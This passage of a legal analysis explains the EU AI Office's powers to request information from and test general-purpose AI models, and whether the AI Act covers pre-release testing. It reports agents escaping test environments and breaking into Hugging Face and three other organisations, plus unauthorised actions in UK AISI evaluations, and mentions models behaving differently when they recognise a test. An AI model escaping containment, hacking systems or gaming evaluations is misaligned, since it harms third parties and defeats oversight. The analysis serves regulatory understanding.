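Alder, the invented model from June 2025, is a harder case because its summary is not due until 2 August 2027. Its provider could say so in its answer, but ignoring the letter would be unwise, because Article 91 covers old and new models alike and the Commission needs the release date to work out which deadline applies. Detailed questions about Alder's copyright policy would be harder to justify as necessary before the duty takes effect.

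### Could a provider decline to answer?

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that answering was optional. Under Article 75a, which covers AI systems, the AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. In a simple request, the Office must tell the company that it does not have to answer, but that any answer must be correct and not misleading. In a decision, the Office must mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer and the company's right to have the Court of Justice review the decision.

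Under Article 91, which covers models, answering a request is mandatory: the provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, and the Commission does not first have to adopt a decision demanding the information. In July 2026, the EU's legislators amended the rules for AI systems to create a choice between simple requests and decisions, but they did not extend it to models. Providers that received the August letters under Article 91 therefore had to answer them.

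Virkkunen's statements support this reading. Before the powers took effect, she said requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe. Mondaq also describes the requests as legally binding.

In practice the Commission may be more lenient than the law requires. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. The Act does not require a second request, so a provider that waits for one is relying on the Commission's leniency. The word "simple" in the title may just mean that the Commission had not adopted a formal decision.

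A provider that finds a question excessive can raise this with the Office, but Article 91 does not mention a right to court review of the request. It is unclear whether the Court would hear a challenge to the request itself or only to a fine for refusing to answer.

### When the answer is itself a breach

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists separate grounds for fining a provider. One is infringing the relevant provisions of the Act. Another is failing to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can fine a provider on the second ground alone, and the maximum fine is the same for both. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own", according to The Next Web.

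Suppose Birch is well protected and properly tested, but its provider tells the Office that three outside teams examined the model before release. One of them started a week after release. The Commission could fine the provider for the incorrect answer, even though the model complies with the rules.

This rule makes sense because the Office depends heavily on the provider's own account when it checks a model. If a false answer carried no penalty unless the Office also proved another breach, a provider with something to hide would have a strong reason to lie.

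The Act does not define "incorrect", "incomplete" or "misleading", but their ordinary meanings are fairly clear. An answer is incorrect if Birch's provider reports two security incidents when its records show five. It is incomplete if the Office asked for all security incidents and the provider lists only those it considers serious. A misleading answer can consist entirely of true statements. For example, the provider might write that independent experts tested Birch before release, without mentioning that they tested an earlier version.

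The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider might therefore avoid a fine for a mistake it missed despite careful checks, but probably not for an incorrect figure that nobody checked. Mondaq advises companies to verify their answers thoroughly before sending them. A record of those checks would help a provider show that it was not negligent.

The Commission has five years from the day of an incomplete, incorrect or misleading answer to impose a fine for it. Each investigative step, including a further request for information, restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of such information.

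### How answers fail

Some failures are obvious on the day the answer is due, but the Office discovers others only when it compares the answer with information from elsewhere.

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The provider does not answer | The deadline passes, and the Commission may send a second request |
| The answer arrives late | The Commission's acknowledgement has a date after the deadline |
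| Officials cannot open the file or verify the signature | The Commission tells the provider, and the document counts as not received |
| The provider skips a question or a document | Officials check the answer against the request |
| The provider reads a question too narrowly | A journalist or researcher describes an incident that the answer left out |
| The answer covers the wrong version of a model | The version or release date does not match the provider's published summary |
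| A figure or statement is wrong | It contradicts an incident report or documents that the provider gave to its customers |
| True statements give a false impression | A whistleblower, an outside evaluator or the Commission's own tests give a different account |

The AI Office's powers over model providers are only four months old, so the clearest example of a disputed answer comes from another EU law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which deals with subsidies from governments outside the EU. The Commission has preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu failed to comply with several requests for information under that regulation, and considers that Temu may have obstructed its investigation. The requests concerned the organisation of Temu's EU activities, its IT systems and specific business records, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

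Another difficulty is that a provider may not know the answer. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. If Birch's provider cannot tell how many times its agents left their test environment, it should say so, describe the logs it searched and explain what they do not cover. If it presents the cases it found as the total, its answer could be incorrect or misleading. Similarly, the Commission's rules on training summaries require providers of models released before August 2025 to state and justify any gaps where they cannot recover information despite their best efforts.

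If the information it gathers under Article 91 is not enough, the Commission can test the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq.

### The replies and the follow-up questions

According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the safety questions by early November and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. She did not say whether the companies in the copyright group had also replied. Neither the Commission nor the companies have made the answers public.

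On Friday 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. Article 91 is useful here because it lets the Office ask about all the incidents at once, while an incident report covers only one.

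The Office may have sent some questions about the incidents earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in December, dates them to October, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported on 14 October that requests to the two companies concerned the hacks, although Euronews may have been describing the August requests. Virkkunen called the November letters "more questions", so there were probably at least two rounds.

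OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the questions about the incidents. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. But Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. They said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act contains exemptions for research.

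## Whether the Act reaches conduct before a model's release

The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic concern models that they were testing, so the Commission first has to show that the AI Act covers such tests. The issue can arise as soon as the Commission requests information, because Article 91 lets it ask only for what it needs to assess compliance with the Act. A provider that considers a test exempt can object in its reply. Ignoring the questions would be riskier, because the Commission cannot tell whether the Act applies until it knows which model was involved, when the provider released it and who was using it.

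### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models had got around the protections of a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to ECO, more than 700 agents took part. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had made a configuration error that gave Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. This difference in cause may affect how well each company can defend its precautions, but it has little bearing on whether the Act applies.

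Both companies briefed the Commission early, but the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests, as Euronews reported. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the requests to providers of the most advanced models included a question about whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

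In November the Commission asked more specific questions about how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents, and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and replied on 24 November. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened proceedings, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

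### The argument that the Act does not apply

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A test of an unreleased model seems to fit this wording exactly. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests.

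A provider could reach the same result without the exemption. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, but for GPAI models it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a GPAI model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this reading, a model that has never left the laboratory is not yet legally a GPAI model, and Articles 53 to 55 impose no duties on its developer. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, also starts from the position that the Act applies to a provider of a GPAI model, wherever it is based, only if the provider has placed the model on the market.

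Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free. In the examples Freshfields lists from the Commission's guidelines, outsiders get a model only because the company chose to offer it. OpenAI did not offer its model to Hugging Face, and its agents' break-in was not a supply in any ordinary sense. Scannell made a similar point about AI systems, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

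The Commission must therefore show that the testing exemption does not protect the company. Because defeating the exemption does not automatically bring the model within the scope of the Act, the Commission must also show either that the model was on the EU market or that a duty applied before it got there.

### The arguments that the Act does apply

The Commission has not published a legal analysis of the incidents. Its press statements, and what people familiar with its plans have told reporters, suggest three ways of applying the Act.

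#### Testing as internal use

In September the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. The Commission planned to assess each incident separately.

This argument relies on the guidelines, which include some internal use among their examples of placing a model on the market. But under Recital 97 of the Act, a company's own model stays outside the rules if it serves "purely internal processes", is not essential to any product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The law firm Clifford Chance considers the examples useful but not sufficient in themselves, and expects a case-by-case assessment (*GPAI Guidelines Insights*, 2025).

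The argument is weak for tests. A company has to test a model before it can sell it, so one could call almost every test before release essential to a future service. The Act's exemption for testing would then cover almost nothing, and a court is unlikely to accept a reading of non-binding guidelines that has this result. The Commission could argue instead that a break-in affects people's rights, for example if the agents read personal data. But that would depend on what the agents found, and the companies could reply that the recital covers the effects of an internal process, not accidents.

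Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the promise of case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption.

#### Escape from the test environment

In October a Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

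Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, also thinks the exemption applies only inside the test environment. He told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

Article 2(8) gives this view limited support, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that term for a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. Nobody at OpenAI planned to try out its agents on Hugging Face's servers. Uuk's point is stronger if it rests on the ordinary meaning of "testing", because a company testing a model inside a closed environment is no longer just testing it when the model attacks someone else's computers.

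Even if a court agreed, the model would still not be on the market, because the Act does not list an effect on the EU market as a way of placing a model there. The closest provision is Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It concerns AI systems, not models, and a company is not using an agent's output in any normal sense when the agent breaks into its server.

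#### Risk assessment during development

The sources who told Bloomberg about a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research had a different kind of case in mind, in which the alleged breach would be in the company's preparations and the escape would be evidence of it.

Article 55 is the best textual support for this approach. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Recital 114 adds that providers should evaluate these models, particularly before first placing them on the market, and take measures throughout a model's life cycle. Under the guidelines, the life cycle starts with the large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) and includes later development by the same provider.

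The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can also arise during training, before the model's release. According to Lexis+, a Commission question-and-answer paper recognises that this and other duties of model providers relate to development. Scannell's statement that the Act does not apply to development is therefore too broad.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, goes further than the Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that signatories assess risks throughout a model's life cycle, including development before release, and continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also tell the AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. These commitments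 are good evidence of what careful companies do, but the Code cannot extend the Act's scope.

Article 55 applies to GPAI models with systemic risk, but Article 3(63) excludes models in development from the definition of a GPAI model. The most natural way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duty as starting when the provider releases the model and then also covering how it handled risks during development. On this reading, a company that released a model after an unsafe test could not use the exclusion to withhold its earlier risk assessment from the Commission. If it never released the model, the duty might never apply.

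### How the arguments apply to three kinds of model

Whether the Act applies depends heavily on which model is being tested. Suppose that Birch's provider has three models. Birch has been on the EU market since September 2025, Birch 2 is its unreleased successor, and Cedar will only ever be used by the company's own staff. In a cybersecurity test, each model's agents leave the test environment and break into a server in France.

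| Argument | Birch (released) | Birch 2 (unreleased successor) | Cedar (used only in-house) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) exempts testing before market placement | Fails | Strong | Strong until staff start using Cedar |
| The duties cover only models on the market | Fails | Strong | Depends on what staff use Cedar for |
| Article 55 covers risks from development | Strong | Strong only after release | Depends on whether in-house use counts as market placement |
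| Internal use can count as market placement | Not needed | Weak | Strong if Cedar is essential to a service |
| The Code covers the whole life cycle | Helps to interpret Article 55 | Commits the provider, but does not extend the Act | Commits the provider, but does not extend the Act |
| An escape ends the exemption | Not needed | Defeats the exemption, but does not put the model on the market | Defeats the exemption, but does not put the model on the market |
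| A released model took part | Decisive | Covers only the released model | Covers only the released model |

#### A model already on the market

Article 2(8) exempts testing "prior to" market placement, so it does not cover the provider's tests of Birch. Article 55 requires such tests, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It would be odd if the Act required these tests but did not regulate how the provider ran them.

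The provider might reply that it was testing a new version of Birch, or a version with its safeguards switched off. Under the guidelines, later development by the same provider is part of the same model's life cycle, so in the Commission's view neither version would be a separate, unreleased model. The provider's better defence is on the merits, because one escape does not prove that its risk assessment was inadequate.

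Tests by outsiders are harder to judge. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations. According to Euronext, the institute ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and found 19 such actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's agent took 17 of the 19. If a model is on the EU market at the time, its provider cannot rely on the exemption. But the provider did not design the test environment, and the Commission would have to ask what the provider should have told the testers about the model's behaviour.

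Whether a released model took part may also matter in the Hugging Face case. Two OpenAI models were involved, and MLex described them as unreleased. The Commission asked both companies which models were involved. If OpenAI's replies show that one of them was already available in the EU, the Commission could base its case on that model and avoid much of the dispute.

#### An unreleased successor

The companies' strongest arguments concern conduct before a model's release. If Birch 2 comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model that the company has not supplied to anyone, and its tests fall under the exemption in Article 2(8). The escape might take the incident out of the exemption, but the Commission would still have to show that a duty applied to Birch 2 on the day of the test.

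If the provider instead made Birch 2 by training Birch further, the guidelines would treat the two, despite the new name, as stages of one model that is already on the market. A court could disagree, since the guidelines do not bind it.

The Commission could also use an incident involving Birch 2 to investigate the provider's tests of Birch, which Article 55 clearly covers. A company probably tests its released and unreleased models with much the same staff, software and security rules, so the escape could be evidence that its tests of Birch are unsafe too. The Commission could ask about containment in general without deciding the status of Birch 2. Its questions about changes in the companies' practices would suit such a case.

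If the provider put Birch 2 on the EU market a few months after the escape, the Commission could then examine whether the company had assessed the risks during development. The provider therefore has a reason to fix the problem and document the fix before release, even if it believes the Act did not apply at the time of the test.

#### A model used only inside the company

Companies often use their newest models internally before they sell them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and that Anthropic let its staff use early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. Such use goes beyond testing, but it happens before the company releases the model to anyone outside.

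Pistillo's main argument for covering these models is based on their use in AI systems. Staff usually use a model through an agent or another tool, and that tool is an AI system. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. So if engineers in Dublin use a coding agent built on Cedar, Cedar could fall under Chapter V even though nobody outside the company can buy it.

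Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching the phrase "placing on the market" to cover all use within a business, which would remove most of its difference from "putting into service". However, the argument relies on a recital, which helps to interpret the Act but does not create duties by itself, and the same recital exempts some purely internal processes. It is also unclear what "in the Union" means for a model that runs on servers in the United States and is used only by staff in California.

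Whether the rules cover Cedar therefore depends on how the staff use it. If Cedar screens customers' requests to Birch for misuse, the company could hardly deny that Cedar is essential to a service. If it only drafts internal minutes, Recital 97 probably keeps it outside the rules. If researchers use it to train future models, the company might rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Commission could answer that research meant to produce the company's next commercial model does not have a solely scientific purpose.

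Pistillo and Apollo Research read Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, planning, training and testing Cedar are exempt, but the exemption ends when the company gives Cedar to its staff. If the agents escaped in a test before then, the provider would be in the same position as with Birch 2. A later escape would be much harder to describe as part of development.

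### What the Commission or a court would have to settle

If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to choose among these arguments, and the Court of Justice would have the final say on the Commission's reading of the Act. For each incident, the Commission and the Court would need to establish whether the model was on the EU market, whether it was a stage of a released model, and whether the company's staff were already using it in the EU. The companies hold nearly all the evidence on these points. The main legal question would be whether Article 55 can apply to the development of a model before its release.

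Hugging Face is an American company, but Euronews reported that it operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU. Under the Commission official's theory, the Act applies because of the effect on the EU market, so the case would depend on proof of harm in Europe. Under the risk-assessment theory, harm in Europe would help show a systemic risk but would not decide whether the Act applied.

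The companies could also object that the Commission may not fine them for conduct before the Act allowed fines. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers took effect, although the duties had applied for almost a year. They could add that the Commission had promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith during the first year. The Commission would avoid most of these objections if it could show that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August.

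The Commission could also settle part of the question without a case, by revising its guidelines to explain when testing and internal use fall under the Act. That would give providers the clarity Lagodinsky asked for, but a company could still challenge that interpretation in court.

If the Court adopted the narrow reading, it would be up to the EU's legislators to change the law. Lagodinsky told MLex that the Act would need an update if the exemption covered models that break out of their tests, because he thinks the risk arises when the technology exists, not when a company sells it. Meanwhile, victims would have to rely on other laws, such as those on hacking and damages. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps in those laws with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, after the withdrawal of a proposed EU directive on AI liability.

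## Testing a model: access, experts and conditions

If a provider's answers leave it unclear whether its model complies with the AI Act, the Commission can test the model under Article 92. The Act calls this an evaluation. Articles 2 to 4 of the Procedural Regulation set out what access the provider must give and which experts the Commission may use.

### When the Commission may test a model

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers every GPAI model. The Act does not define "insufficient". A missing or evasive answer would count as insufficient, and a complete answer probably could too. For example, if Birch's provider reports that Birch refuses 99% of requests for help with hacking,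 officials cannot tell from that answer whether the figure is right.

The Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The words "in particular" mean that the Office does not have to wait for an alert. It also does not need to have requested information first or to suspect a breach, so it could test Birch simply because researchers had published worrying results. Alder is not a model with systemic risk, so the Office could test it only to check compliance.

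Testing an unreleased model such as Birch 2 would reopen the dispute over the Act's scope, because Article 92 does not cover Birch 2 if it is not yet legally a GPAI model.

Before any evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Office does not need the Board's approval, and the Act sets no deadline for the Board's reply. Uuk reports that the Board last met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March. To start testing this winter, the Office would therefore have to consult the Board between meetings.

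The Office may then invite the provider to a structured dialogue about its internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This helps officials learn which versions of the model exist and decide what to ask for. The dialogue is also the provider's best chance to influence the terms of access, but the Office can skip it. Like a request for information, the invitation restarts the five-year time limit for fines.

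Some evaluations need no access request. Officials can download a model's weights if the provider publishes them, and they can use many other models through an ordinary customer account. But such an account comes with the provider's filters and usage limits, and the provider can see every prompt.

### What the access decision must specify

When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state the legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline and the fines for failing to give access. Under Article 2 of the Procedural Regulation, which the Commission adopted in July, it makes the request in a formal decision, which must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may set minimum technical requirements, including for latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time).

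The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is the main legal limit on what the Commission can demand. Within that limit, the provider must give access to every element of the model needed for the evaluation, without undue delay. The regulation sets no minimum period for providing access. A provider can ask for more time in the same way as with a request for information.

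Failure to give access is a separate ground for a fine, with the general cap of 3% of turnover or €15 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, incorrectly gives the maximum as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

### Kinds of access

The regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may request. The March 2026 draft already included access to weights and hosting infrastructure, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text doesn't define the kinds of access, so the descriptions below follow AI developers' common usage.

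| Kind of access | What testers can do | What they can learn that the rows above do not show |
|---|---|---|
| API (a programming interface) | Send prompts and read the answers, as customers do | How the product behaves with its safeguards on |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the company keeps to itself, such as Birch without its filters | What the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards |
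| Inspecting and changing the system state | Pause an agent in the middle of a task, read or edit its memory, then let it continue | What led the model to act as it did, and whether it acts differently when it seems to recognise a test |
| Source code | Read the software that trains, runs and monitors the model | Whether filters and monitoring work as the provider describes, even in situations that no test triggered |
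| Model weights | Run the model on other machines, retrain it and study its internal calculations | How easily a thief could remove the safeguards, and which abilities appear only after further training |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the servers, user permissions and network connections | Who could copy the weights, and whether test environments are really cut off from the internet |
| The same access as employees | Use whatever the provider's staff use | Whether the staff have better tools or versions than the ones the testers received |

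The kinds of access cannot be strictly ranked by how much they reveal. Source code, for example, reveals much less about an AI model than about ordinary software, because what a model has learned is in its weights. Someone who had all of Birch's code but not its weights could not find out whether Birch can write a computer virus. But the code would help an official check whether the provider's monitoring covers all customers or only some.

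Testing through an API has a similar limit. When Birch declines a request, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that checks each prompt. A separate filter gives no protection if someone steals the weights. Testers need a version without the filter to tell the two apart.

The access employees have is a useful yardstick, because a provider can hardly call a tool too dangerous or too complicated for testers if its own engineers use it every day. Under the regulation, the Commission may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees" and for further access beyond that.

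Access to hosting infrastructure is the most likely to cause practical problems. The AI Office has no power to inspect a company's premises over a model, and the regulation leaves open whether access to the infrastructure includes entry to a data centre. Many providers also rent their servers. Birch's provider might have to ask permission from its cloud company, which has no duty under Article 92.

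### Constraints on testing and the provider's logs

Providers must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. In a test of hacking ability, such constraints would include a filter that blocks every prompt about hacking, a low cap on the number of prompts, or software that suspends accounts for suspicious behaviour. "Other" constraints could include terms of service that prohibit attempts to get around safeguards. The word "materially" allows for ordinary security measures, such as two-step login.

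The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track or record officials' access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train the model to do well on them, or work out from the prompts what they suspect.

However, logs also protect the provider, because they would show whether a tester had copied something without permission or an intruder had obtained a tester's password. They would also help a provider dispute the results later. The regulation could have required a sealed log that neither side may open during the tests, but it does not. The Commission can demand only what is necessary, so a provider can still argue that a particular log reveals nothing about the content of the tests.

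### Independent experts

The Commission can test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do it. These experts must meet the same criteria as members of the Scientific Panel: expertise, independence from providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

Article 3 of the Procedural Regulation lists what the Commission takes into account when it judges independence:

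- ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

Suppose an evaluation of Birch starts in January 2027. A laboratory that Birch's provider paid for a test in March 2026 has a relevant contract, and so does one that worked for a competitor. A contract that ended in November 2025 falls outside the 12-month period, but the Commission may look further back because 12 months is a minimum. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The regulation does not specify whether an earlier appointment by the Commission counts for or against a candidate.

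The rule is hard to apply because the best testers often work for providers. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, as the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Each contract gives an evaluator experience, but also a tie to the provider that the Commission must take into account for at least a year. The pool of evaluators is also small. Christoph calls it even thinner than the AI Office's own team for models with systemic risk, and the Action Plan acknowledges that most leading outside evaluators are based outside the EU.

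Experts declare their interests and must remain independent throughout their appointment. They also commit to confidentiality and to maintaining security protocols, which the Commission assesses before appointing them. Under Article 78(2) of the Act, which the regulation extends to experts, they may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it.

A provider may submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert fails the criteria. The regulation gives it no right to see the experts' names before they are appointed, and testing continues while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. (The clause refers to observations under paragraph 4, but the right to make them is in paragraph 5, which looks like a drafting error.) The Commission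 may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence.

Article 4 gives the Commission several ways to find experts. It normally publishes a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, and it can use the replies to build a standing list of people to appoint later without a new procedure. It can also use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, which is probably the fastest route. The panel's expertise includes evaluating what models can do, cyber offence and the cybersecurity of providers, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), which has two researchers on the panel.

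If the panel issues a qualified alert about Birch, the regulation does not prohibit the Commission from directly appointing members who voted for the alert to test whether it was justified. The provider could argue that these members are not objective, but it would have to meet the high standard of proof.

### Contracts and test facilities

The AI Office started to buy outside help before it had any power to demand access. Its tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, sought contractors to support its work under Articles 89, 92 and 93. The contract was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It had six lots:

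1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. cyber offence
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks
6. software and methods for testing AI agents.

The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists €2 million for the cyber lot, €1.8 million each for the first and third lots, and €1.2 million for the manipulation lot, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two. Contractors on the five risk lots hold workshops with the Office to model each risk and set thresholds. They build test tools that only the Commission can see, and write a standard procedure and a reporting template. They also run complex evaluations on demand, including uplift studies, which measure how much more a model helps people with a harmful task than the tools they already have.

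In February 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI announced that it had won the first lot, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The contract runs for three years. The consultancy Technopolis won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, and its work runs until the end of 2028 (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026). If the other contracts are equally long, the Office is spending about €3 million a year on all six lots.

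These contractors may come under scrutiny if the Commission appoints them to evaluate a company's model. SaferAI, for example, backed the open letter calling for firm enforcement. The independence test would not cover this, because it concerns ties to providers, not opinions on enforcement. To object, a provider would have to argue that the organisation cannot work objectively.

The AI Office has some experience of testing AI. In July 2025 it was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that tested AI agents in cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). In September 2026 etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported, citing the German news site Heise, that the Commission was working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic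 and OpenAI about them.

Two other EU projects are easy to confuse with these test environments. Under the Action Plan, the Commission will fund a European evaluation capacity in 2027, which will support the AI Office's regulatory work and test models for providers that follow the Code. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's research centre are due to set up a platform by the end of 2026 where public authorities and infrastructure operators can try out AI for defending their networks. The Action Plan states that the platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act.

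### A cyber evaluation of Birch, from decision to report

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether Birch can break into a company's network without human help. Birch's provider has answered a request for information with a two-page summary stating that the model failed the provider's hardest hacking test, but has not included the test records.

#### Choosing the ground

The Office could argue that the summary is insufficient and check whether the provider met its duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model. It chooses to investigate systemic risk instead, because it would want to know what Birch can do even if the provider's paperwork were perfect. It consults the AI Board.

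#### Talking to the provider

In a structured dialogue, the provider explains that it tested a version of Birch that does not refuse requests and stopped each attempt after one hour. The time limit matters because an agent that fails in one hour may succeed in ten. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety profile, but providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. She considers access necessary but not enough, and proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible.

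#### Choosing the testers

The Commission picks two members of the Scientific Panel and considers a security firm from its standing list. The firm did paid testing on a competitor's model eight months ago. The Commission could still appoint it, but Birch's provider would have good grounds to complain, so it chooses a firm without such a contract.

#### Deciding on access

The Commission requests API access to the released version of Birch and to the version without refusals. It also asks for a way to pause an agent and read its memory, and asks the provider to turn off prompt logging. The provider has ten working days.

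The Commission does not ask for Birch's weights, because the testers can measure the model's hacking ability without them. It would have a good reason to ask for them if it wanted to know how easily someone who stole them could retrain Birch to attack hospitals.

It also sets a minimum throughput of 10,000 tokens per second, a token being a short piece of text, often part of a word. The testers plan 100 attempts of about 20 million tokens each, or 2 billion in total, which would take a little over two days at the minimum rate. At 500 tokens per second it would take 46 days, so a provider could give access on time and still delay the results by weeks. Neither Article 92 nor the Procedural Regulation contains a rule on who pays for the computing.

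#### Running the tests

The testers build a copy of a typical company network and let Birch's agents attack it. They have to make sure the agents cannot leave it. An outside testing partner made the mistake behind the Anthropic incidents, and an evaluation for the Commission could go wrong in the same way.

They also have to decide how many attempts are enough. If Birch fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails 100 times out of 100, the rate is probably below 3%. The lower limit justifies the extra computing when a single success could shut down a hospital.

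Finally, the testers compare the two versions. Suppose the version without refusals breaks in 40 times out of 100, and the released version twice. That would mean Birch is good at hacking, and its safeguards stop most attacks but not all.

#### Writing the report

Neither the Act nor the Procedural Regulation prescribes the form of the report, though the AI Office's contractors are working on a template. A useful report on Birch would describe the versions tested, the tools used, and the number and length of the attempts. It would also list what the testers did not try, since an attack may fail only because they gave the model poor tools.

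The provider has no right to comment on the report at this stage. If the Commission later relies on the report in preliminary findings, the provider will then receive it, possibly with redactions.

A high score does not by itself prove a breach. A provider that had measured the 40% and built its safeguards accordingly might be complying with Article 55. But Birch's provider reported that the model had failed, so the 40% score would suggest that its risk assessment was inadequate. The score could also lead the Commission to ask whether the provider's earlier answer was misleading.

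### What providers could object to

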